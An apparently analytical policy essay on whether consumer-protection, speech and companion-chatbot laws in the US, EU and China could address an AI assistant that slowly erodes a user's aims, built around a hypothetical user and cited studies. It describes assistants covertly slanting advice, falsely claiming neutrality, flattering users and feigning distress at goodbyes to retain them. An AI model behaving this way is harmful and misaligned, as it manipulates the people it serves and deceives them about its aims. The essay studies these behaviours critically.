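Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and critics accused it of becoming a "great national nanny", according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). The FTC set out the unfairness test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress wrote it into the Act in 1994.

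Ana's main obstacle is proving injury. In 1980 the FTC wrote that substantial injury usually involves money or unwarranted risks to health and safety, and that emotional impact and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". A footnote makes an exception for extreme cases where someone can clearly demonstrate a tangible injury, and compares them to harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. Ana would struggle to use even this exception, because she is not upset.

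She could claim a financial loss instead. The FTC does not act on speculative harms, which probably rules out the salary she might have earned as a nurse. A small loss can also be substantial if it affects many people. In the earlier invented example, the slant kept an extra 50 of every 1,000 subscribers paying after eight months. For a service that started with a million subscribers, that would be 50,000 people paying a total of €1 million a month. Whether this money is an injury depends on whether they are getting something they want, and most of them would probably say they are.

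Ana has a stronger argument on whether she could have avoided the injury. She could have closed the app on any evening, but she had no reason to because she did not know that its answers favoured one side. The FTC described its unfairness cases as action against sellers who create or exploit an obstacle to free decisions, which fits an assistant that weakens a person's interest in her own plans. In the same passage, though, the FTC said it did not want "to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions", which the company would certainly quote in its defence.

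The examples in the 1980 letter are also much harsher than Ana's evening conversations. In one, dance studio salesmen worked in teams and would not let a customer leave the room without signing a contract. In another, sellers exerted undue influence over "highly susceptible" buyers by promoting fraudulent cures to people with cancer, which gives some support to the vulnerable-user variant. But the FTC limited this part of its authority to coercive practices that cause significant injury, and calm remarks about debt are not coercive.

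The company would also list benefits, such as companionship and help with other problems. The FTC would have to weigh these benefits and the burdens of any remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate, against the injury. Intent is not part of the test, so a claim about the drift variant is not at a disadvantage. The lie in the hidden-aim variant adds little to a claim because it does not increase the injury.

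### Abusive practices in consumer finance

Companies that offer financial products to consumers face an additional ban on abusive practices, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is its main federal enforcer. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms of a financial product. It is also abusive to take unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

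- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests when choosing or using it
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests

The last item describes Ana's situation better than anything in the FTC Act. She tells the assistant about her quarrel with her sister and her doubts about nursing because she trusts it to be on her side. The definition requires neither a false statement nor a substantial injury. Someone exploits her trust deliberately in the hidden-aim variant, and the company earns money from it in the retention variant. The drift variant is less clear, since "taking advantage" suggests that the company gains from her reliance and perhaps knows that it does. The company could also argue that relying on a chatbot for life advice is unreasonable, especially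 if it had warned her not to.

But the ban covers only consumer financial products and services. These include advice on a person's individual financial matters, so if a company's assistant regularly advised people on student loans, the ban might apply to that advice. It could be abusive for a bank's chatbot to discourage Ana from comparing loans so that she would take the bank's own, but the ban would not cover a chatbot talking her out of nursing because of the night shifts.

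Congress could extend the ban to AI assistants, but the word "interests" would be harder to apply. In finance, interests are fairly easy to identify, because hardly anyone wants to pay a higher fee for the same loan. In Ana's case, the disagreement is about whether her interests lie in becoming a nurse or in having quiet evenings.

### Federal action on companion chatbots

In January 2025, the FTC referred to the Department of Justice a complaint alleging that Snapchat's My AI posed risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman that month, dissented and argued that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. No public lawsuit appears to have followed.

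In the same month, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed an FTC complaint about Replika, alleging deceptive marketing and a design that encourages emotional dependence. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained to the FTC about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that claimed to be licensed. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion platforms faced a 67-page FTC complaint and settled five wrongful-death cases within 14 months. The FTC does not have to respond to such complaints, and it does not appear to have announced a case against a companion app in response.

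The FTC began a broader study on 11 September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide information about their companion chatbots (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). It used its 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC wanted to know how the companies evaluate safety, limit harm to children and teenagers, and inform users and parents of the risks. The study could uncover internal research on how assistants affect their users, but its focus on minors makes it less relevant to a 34-year-old.

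On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC. The investigation began in the summer and has produced no public findings. It concerns unfair or deceptive acts, but neither broadcaster described the specific conduct.

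### The Texas law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a section on the manipulation of human behaviour. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to physically harm themselves, harm another person, or commit a crime.

Giving up a career and not calling a sister are none of these, so the section would not apply to Ana even in the hidden-aim variant. The drift variant would also lack the required intent. The law could apply to a chatbot that encouraged suicide, but only if someone had intended that result, and such cases rarely begin with that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

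An earlier draft from December 2024 went much further, copying most of the EU's ban on manipulative techniques, including the rule that a technique can be banned for its effect on behaviour even if no one intended that effect. Legislators replaced this with the short list in the final law. State laws written specifically for companion chatbots instead rely mostly on disclosure and safety protocols.

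### The First Amendment

The First Amendment prevents the government from restricting speech in most circumstances, but it does not protect false or misleading advertising, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Central Hudson* (1980). The FTC could therefore act against a false claim of neutrality or an unsupported claim about well-being with little constitutional risk. A First Amendment problem arises if a regulator or court objects to the advice itself.

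The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open for later in the case. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to an Associated Press report published by the Free Speech Center at MTSU.

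Two other parts of the ruling are more useful for Ana's case. Judge Conway allowed product-liability claims over defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. Advice about nursing looks like an idea, so Ana's lawyer would have to argue that the slant is a defect in how the company trained the model. That argument is most plausible in the drift variant. Law professor Eric Goldman thinks the distinction between defects and ideas is illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it communicates (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

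The judge also let a claim under Florida's deceptive-practices law continue. It was based partly on characters that insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Psychologist". Goldman objects that these were part of the entertainment, not marketing. If the judge was right, a chatbot's false statement about itself can count as a statement by the company. That would matter in the hidden-aim variant, where the assistant tells Ana mid-conversation that it is neutral.

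Midwestern Citizen reports in *When Chatbots Talk* that the case settled along with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. It therefore produced no appeal ruling on the speech question, and no federal appeals court appears to have decided that question since. In one of the cases now under way, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. That suit alleges that ChatGPT spurred young people to crime and violence, so it may not settle how the law treats ordinary advice.

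Those who want to protect chatbot output warn that the government could otherwise control what chatbots say. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), warns of "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems may provide. It adds that people who dislike a view could sue to make developers remove it. The civil-liberties lawyer Becca Branum, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, gives the example of a government that allowed chatbots to recognise only two genders. She compares the chatbot suits to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

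On the other side, Garcia argued that the First Amendment protects speech, not text that a program predicts (Law360, *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, 2025). On this view, speech requires someone with something to express. The argument fits the drift variant best, since no person decided to tell Ana that an easy life is better. In the hidden-aim variant, a person did decide on the message, so the advice has a stronger claim to be speech, though the lie about neutrality does not. But this argument does not remove Ana's own right to receive the assistant's replies, and she wants to keep receiving them.

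If the replies are speech, advice about how to live probably gets strong protection. A rule against encouraging people to settle for less would let an assistant praise ambition but not contentment, and US courts are especially hostile to laws that favour one viewpoint. Giving the advice in private to a paying client does not necessarily reduce the protection. In *Otto v. City of Boca Raton* (2020), a federal appeals court blocked local bans on talk therapy that aimed to change minors' sexual orientation, because the bans depended on what the therapist said.

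Supporters of regulation can reply that therapists and lawyers are still liable for careless advice, even though their work is almost entirely words. A similar duty for AI companies could govern how they test their assistants, without listing approved views about work and family. However, malpractice law relies on professional standards, and there is no accepted standard for advising someone whether to become a nurse.

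A duty to disclose would be easier to defend. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to require businesses to give customers factual and uncontroversial information about their services. The label "In our tests, this assistant discouraged long-term plans more often than it encouraged them" could qualify if the tests were sound, but "This assistant will make you settle for less" would not, because it is a judgment about how people should live. The ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, criticises the FTC's proposed policy for largely avoiding the question of when an AI company's conduct is protected speech. The FTC would have to answer that question before requiring either kind of label.

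## Emotional dependence and companion chatbots

Since 2025, legislators in the United States, China and the EU have written rules for chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Most of these rules concern the relationship between user and chatbot, so a regulator can apply them without identifying a particular decision that the chatbot distorted. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, define AI companions as chatbots designed for "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions". They found in May 2026 that the EU had no legal framework specifically for companions, and the European Commission proposed its first rules for them that September.

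### Dependence, addictive design and changed values

Emotional dependence on a chatbot can be strong. According to Mills, users reported grief when Replika restricted its romantic features in February 2023. Addictive design means features that encourage compulsive or excessive use of a service, such as videos that play automatically and "streaks", which reward people for using an app many days in a row.

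Emotional dependence and features that encourage repeated use can both occur without manipulation. A widower may depend on a chatbot that is honest with him and never tries to keep him talking, and a language app can openly use a streak counter to encourage daily practice. A chatbot can also manipulate someone in a single conversation, as in a scam, without making them dependent.

A change of values is also different, because it concerns what a person wants from life, not how much they need the chatbot. A teenager can be unable to sleep without talking to a companion chatbot and still want to be a doctor. Ana has dropped two aims, but nothing in the basic case shows that she would struggle without the assistant.

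Dependence can still make people's values more likely to change. Someone who relies on an assistant for comfort hears more of its opinions and may have fewer friends who would dispute those opinions. Mills describes a Stanford study from August 2026 in which people with few offline contacts who sought emotional support from Character.AI became lonelier over time. Rules against dependence might therefore indirectly protect some people's aims, especially in the vulnerable-user variant.

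### Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act

Article 14 of the KIDS Act covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. According to Roeingh and to Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, it would require providers to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence
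- refrain by default from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it
- assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, although micro and small firms would not have to do the monitoring
- offer parental tools that enable and control access for children under 13

If a chatbot is part of a social network, video platform or game, the provider could not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

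Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the proposal would protect everyone under 18 and apply wherever the provider is based. It would generally ban children under 13 from having social media accounts, but it would not ban young children from using companion chatbots. Galissaire asks what evidence justifies the difference.

The extension to general chatbots matters for Ana because her assistant need not be marketed as a companion. Roeingh points out that the proposal's two categories matter little legally because the same duties apply to both. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) supports this approach, concluding that policy cannot meaningfully separate companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship, since the risks come from the same technology and design features. But ITIF, a technology think tank, objects in *Bans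 on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) that bans on companions often also regulate general chatbots and hinder young people's legitimate uses. Article 14 partly avoids this objection because it restricts how chatbots are designed and leaves minors free to use them.

### When attachment becomes dependence

Roeingh considers distinguishing attachment from dependence the proposal's toughest problem. A child may return to the same chatbot, confide in it and find comfort without obvious harm. In his view, the grey area begins when the chatbot acts upset as the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Providers would have to predict before release which designs are likely to cause dependence, which the proposal does not clearly distinguish from attachment.

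It is also unclear what counts as simulating a relationship. Consistently warm and agreeable answers can have the same effect as a chatbot calling itself a friend. Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address the training that produces such answers. This gap may matter less than it seems, because Article 14 covers "system behaviors" as well as features. If training made an assistant behave in a way likely to create dependence, the provider would have to change that behaviour even if nobody had intended it.

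Galissaire reports on a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers aged 11 to 17. Among teenagers who used AI companions, 59% felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general chatbots. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all respondents. She warns that the first finding does not show addiction and that the second does not show that companions cause unhappiness, because unhappy teenagers may be more likely to use them.

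The Commission justifies the limit on memory in recital 32 by saying that a chatbot with a lasting memory can accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. But a chatbot that forgets could miss vital context. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening to a chatbot that has forgotten them by the next day. The safety exception is meant for such cases, but a provider cannot always tell in advance which remarks will matter. If it keeps everything as a precaution, the exception could make the limit much less effective.

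### Addictive design in the two EU proposals

The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act both use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that no EU legislative text had done so before. The main practical difference is that the KIDS Act forbids certain designs for minors, while the Digital Fairness Act lets adults switch them off.

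Article 9 of the KIDS Act would ban social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. According to Galissaire, its examples include endless feeds without meaningful breaks and features that take benefits away from users who don't return regularly. Article 14 has separate rules for chatbots, which Article 9 does not list.

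Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and what Domínguez de Olazábal calls "certain AI interactions". The Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026), summarising press reports on a leaked draft, described these interactions as AI features that simulate relationships to keep users engaged. Traders would have to let consumers turn such features off. The Commission could later add features to the list through delegated acts.

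The Commission considered switching off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this option partly because of concerns about business models and the consumer experience, although 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Virkkunen justified the decision by saying that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears that the switches will become another "stupid cookie banner" that people click away.

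ITIF (2026) rejects the whole category. Its head of European technology policy, Patrick Grady, argues that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction and that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. His point about evidence is a fair objection to the word "addictive", but the proposals test for use, and a person can use something more than they want to without having a disorder. His objection to "excessive" is stronger, because somebody has to decide how many hours of conversation are too many.

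An off switch also fits a chatbot less well than a video feed. A company can stop the next video from playing without changing anything else, but an assistant's warmth is part of every answer it gives, so the company might have to offer a second version with a plainer manner. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies could use the switch to defend designs that the proposal's separate ban on manipulative interfaces might already forbid.

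### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

The best-known evidence on how companion apps keep people talking comes from Julian De Freitas and colleagues' *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined how six popular apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes, 200 for each app. Five of the apps used manipulative tactics in an average of 37% of their replies, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, the well-being app Flourish, never used them, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

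The tactics included asking why the user was leaving so soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to need the user, and writing as if the chatbot were physically holding the user back. Some replies ignored the goodbye.

The researchers then ran four experiments with about 3,300 adults in the United States, in which chatbots gave either a neutral or a manipulative reply to a goodbye. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect. But the manipulative replies also led some people to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it, so a company may lose customers by using these tactics.

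The factor of 14 partly reflects a very low baseline, because most people leave after a neutral goodbye. The experiments also measured behavior only in the minutes after a farewell, not whether anyone became dependent over months. They are good evidence that a particular kind of message keeps people in a conversation, which makes that kind of message practical to ban, but they do not show that it changes what people want from life.

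### State laws in the United States

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which probably includes Ana's assistant. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. For users they know are minors, they must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit content. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

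An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the law. The final text does not mention beliefs, values or emotional dependence.

New York's AI companion law has applied since 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They must also notify users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The notice requirement protects adults as well as children, but Ana already knows she is talking to a chatbot. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

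Two laws passed in 2026 go further, and both apply from 1 January 2027. Washington's HB 2225 requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques when the user is a minor. The techniques include excessive praise meant to create attachment, pretending to be lonely or hurt when the user wants to leave, and output designed to isolate the user from family or friends. Oregon's SB 1546 has similar rules for minors on simulated distress and unpredictable rewards. Both states allow private lawsuits.

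Washington's rule on isolation is the most relevant to Ana's case, since her assistant responded to every mention of her sister by talking about how calm things had been. If she were 15, a lawyer could argue that this promoted isolation from her family. But the rule requires that the output be designed to do so, which is hard to show in the drift variant, and it would not cover the nursing plan at all.

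Connecticut's SB 5 deals mainly with protecting minors, according to Mills. California's SB 300, a bill that cleared a committee on 13 August 2026, included measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI interaction in December 2025. It issued the final version with four other agencies, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction, and they protect adults as well as minors.

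The rules forbid providers from pandering to users excessively or inducing emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. They also forbid emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. The draft would have barred providers from making "controlling users' psychology" a design goal and required them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

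These provisions fit Ana's case better than any of the American laws. The term "excessive pandering" could cover the behavior of an assistant that learned to comfort her because people rate comfort highly. The rule on decisions could cover her giving up her plan to become a nurse, but only if that decision was unreasonable, and many people would think it sensible.

China's general rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also require services to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese law therefore regulates the values a chatbot expresses, but it does so to uphold the values the state favours. An assistant that led a user towards those values would be unlikely to break the rule.

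| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Closest wording to a change of values |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal | Simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependence |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposal | Features that encourage compulsive or excessive use |
| California SB 243 | In force | None |
| New York companion law | In force | None |
| Washington HB 2225 | Passed; applies from 1 January 2027 | Isolation from family and friends, for minors |
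| Oregon SB 1546 | Passed; applies from 1 January 2027 | Simulated distress when a minor wants to leave |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force | Emotional manipulation leading to unreasonable decisions |

### The minor and retention variants

If Ana were 15, Article 14 of the KIDS Act would help her more than any other rule in the table, assuming the EU adopts it. A regulator could object to the assistant's design without proving that Ana herself had become dependent. The evidence might include how warmly the assistant talks about their evenings together and how users her age react when the service is unavailable. The memory rule would also stop the assistant from building on doubts she had expressed the week before, but the assistant could still answer each new mention of nursing with the same remarks about night shifts.

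The American reminders would do much less. If Ana talks to the assistant for 40 minutes a night, she spends 160 hours with it over 240 nights, but no single conversation reaches the three hours that trigger California's break reminder.

Albert, Sax and Helberger argue that business models based on engagement predictably lead to addictive design, and the company in the retention variant has such a motive. If its tuning made the assistant simulate a close relationship so that Ana would keep coming back, Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act should give her a way to turn that off. But she may not use it, because she enjoys the conversations.

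The legal test also does not exactly match the company's motive. Ana pays €20 a month however much she talks, so the company needs her to renew, not necessarily to talk more. An assistant that made her content with ten pleasant minutes a night could keep her subscribed for years without her use ever looking compulsive or excessive. The KIDS Act might still cover that assistant if the provider had never checked her age.

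### If Ana could stop tomorrow

Suppose Ana, at 34, spends two weeks in the mountains without her phone. She does not miss the assistant and could cancel it without hesitation when she comes home, but she still does not want to be a nurse or call her sister.

Ana is not emotionally dependent on the assistant and does not use it compulsively, but some of the rules would still apply to the company. New York requires its notice regardless of how attached a user is, and Article 14 of the KIDS Act concerns a design's likely effects on users in general. If the design made many teenagers dependent, the provider might have to change it for everyone whose age it had not checked. But the provider would not be making the change because of Ana's loss, and the new version might discourage her just as much.

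Laws without a dependence test could still be used. In the hidden-aim variant, the assistant's claim to be neutral is false whether or not she can stop using it. Article 5 of the AI Act does not require dependence either, but its conditions on technique, distorted behaviour and significant harm would be as hard to meet as before. The company would probably argue that she was free all along because she could leave so easily. That is a good answer to a claim that it trapped her, but not to a claim that it changed what she wanted, since cancelling the subscription would not restore either aim.

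A company could design an assistant that avoids dependence and still changes people's values. The assistant could end every conversation after 20 minutes, keep no memory from one day to the next, never flatter users and remind them that it is software. It could also answer every question about ambition by dwelling on its drawbacks. It would probably comply with Article 14 and all the state laws described here.

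A rule against this would have to address what the assistant says about how to live, and the KIDS Act avoids such rules. Dreyer explains that the EU can base the proposal on its power to regulate the internal market because it deals almost entirely with design, which does not depend on national and cultural standards for judging content. Without such standards, it would be much harder to decide which aims an assistant may discourage.

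## Proving gradual influence and enforcing the rules

Even if a law clearly covered advice about how to live, an authority would have to show that the advice affected the user. For the manipulation ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Commission requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The ban does not cover changes caused by outside factors that the provider could neither foresee nor control, and many such factors arise in a person's private life over eight months.

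### What Ana's chat history can prove

Suppose Ana hands over all 240 conversations, and an investigator finds that she mentioned nursing school 100 times. The assistant answered with a drawback 80 times and with encouragement 20 times. This is good evidence of a slant, but it does not show that the slant changed what Ana did.

Nobody can rerun the eight months with an even-handed assistant, so there is nothing to compare the chat history with. It also contains no decisive message. When a chatbot talks someone into a fraudulent investment, an investigator can match the message to the bank transfer, but a remark about student debt on the 97th evening has no matching event. Ana's rent may also have gone up, a friend may have left nursing, or her boss may have offered her better hours, and she may not have told the assistant about any of it.

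Ana could instead have influenced the assistant. If she was already losing interest, she would have sounded doubtful when she brought up the application forms, and an assistant trained on user approval would have agreed with her. A transcript can look almost the same whether the assistant talked the user out of a plan or the user talked herself out of it while the assistant agreed. The order of events helps a little to distinguish the two cases. If the assistant began raising drawbacks while Ana was still enthusiastic, it was probably not just following her mood.

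The Commission adds that a system's opacity or transparency may affect the conclusion about causation, but it does not say in whose favour. An authority could argue that a company that kept no useful records should not benefit from their absence, but the guidelines do not state this.

### Evidence from many users

A randomised trial would deal with most of these problems. The company could randomly assign new users to the current assistant or to a version that gives balanced answers about people's plans, and survey both groups about their aims at the start and after eight months. Rent rises and unrelated changes of heart would be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference in how many people had dropped their aims would suggest that the assistant caused it.

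Companies could run this comparison, since they already run similar ones to find out which features keep subscribers. An outside researcher would have to recruit thousands of people and keep them talking to a particular chatbot for months. Asking for consent could also skew the results, because people who know that a study is about losing their ambitions may guard them more closely. Researchers usually handle this by describing the study in general terms and explaining its purpose afterwards.

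Comparing model versions is cheaper. If a company releases an update to some users before others, and the first group starts giving up plans more often, the update is a likely cause. If everyone receives it on the same day, the evidence is weaker, because something else may have changed at the same time. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. This gives some reason to expect differences between models, so a regulator could ask why one assistant influences its users more than a competitor's does.

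Training records can show how the slant arose, and internal tests can show whether the provider could have foreseen its effect. For example, a test with simulated users might have revealed the pattern before release. But neither kind of record would show how many real people changed their plans.

### How far conversation moves opinions

Most research on AI persuasion is about politics, partly because opinions about policy are easy to measure on a scale. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The humans included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, some of whom had researched their topics in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems still persuaded people more reliably, and they raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children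 as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

The researchers traced this advantage mainly to how much information the systems could deliver quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to writing at human speed and length. Ana's assistant works differently, since it makes short, calm remarks and never argues a case. The study proves that AI conversation can change minds and behaviour, so a company could not plausibly deny that in general, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a slow slant.

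*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), comes much closer to Ana's situation. They divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
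- The last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equal to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users to sit through an argument.

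This is the best evidence a company could cite in the hidden-aim variant, where someone has secretly instructed the assistant to steer Ana. But people may go weeks without mentioning economic policy to a chatbot, while Ana keeps bringing up her plans. She also talks to her assistant for eight months rather than eight weeks, and nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing, level off or disappear over that time. Parties, news and friends support political views, though a private plan to go back to school may have much less support.

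The open conversation had the larger effect, but people in that group heard a whole conversation's worth of argument, so secrecy can still matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) examined what happens when users learn about a persuasive chatbot's intent. Disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The researchers deliberately chose issues on which AI had been persuasive before, so the figure may not apply elsewhere. The finding still supports the argument that Ana would have resisted more if she had known about the instruction.

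Results from experiments on manipulation also carry over poorly from one subject to another. Akbulut and colleagues found that Google's model had its strongest effects on financial choices and its weakest on health, and that effects also differed between India and the two Western countries. When they told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. But appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. The researchers list companionship and mental health, the settings closest to Ana's evenings, among those that still need study.

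False beliefs may be easier to correct than aims a person has given up are to restore. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Neither remedy would help Ana much, because her assistant's remarks about debt and night shifts are already accurate.

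There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results in studies have not translated into real-world persuasion. A regulator could answer that a gradual change in private aims would leave few public traces. This possibility justifies looking harder, but an authority cannot fine anyone because of it.

### Studies that measure values

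In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, people filled in a standard questionnaire about what matters to them. For the second dilemma only, 150 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers told the models not to recommend anything or promote any values.

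The conversations still shifted people's priorities towards personal goals and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). By the third dilemma, which came a few minutes later and involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities had moved, which is a reason to be careful with users' own accounts of how an assistant affected them.

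The experiment helps a regulator in the drift variant because nobody had told the models to steer people in any direction. The shift it found only partly fits Ana's case. Caring less about social ties could help explain why she stopped wanting to call her sister, but the shift came mainly from people valuing achievement and status more, which is not an obvious reason to give up a career.

The company would emphasise that the effect faded. But a temporary shift can have permanent results if it comes at the right moment. If Ana opened the application form, talked it over with the assistant and let the deadline pass that evening, a change in her priorities lasting only an hour would have been enough. The nightly conversations might also renew the shift before it wore off, although no experiment has tested this.

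Earlier work suggests some effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments designed to change people's values, which found small to medium effects. The effect was still detectable four weeks after one 30-minute session. They also describe an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot built to change moral judgments had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. These results are more relevant to the hidden-aim variant than to an accident of training.

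*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used a longer trial, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned some participants to personal topics and some to impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. They report that AI emotional support shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen it. A change in preference is much smaller than a change in someone's idea of a good life. But the trial shows that researchers can randomise a month of daily conversation, and a study of life aims could use the same design with different questions. No published study appears to have done this over several months.

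### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used a model to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. One of its scales, for distorted value judgments, measures how far users hand moral questions over to the assistant, for example by repeatedly asking whether they are a good person or whether a partner is toxic. Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Personal topics were riskier, with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle having at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

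The researchers found no conversation in this sample in which the user's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted. They warn that this does not prove it never happens, because their method relied on users recognising the harm within the same conversation. People may regret a choice without telling the assistant, or their values may be distorted gradually and they may notice only years later. The study also examined each conversation separately.

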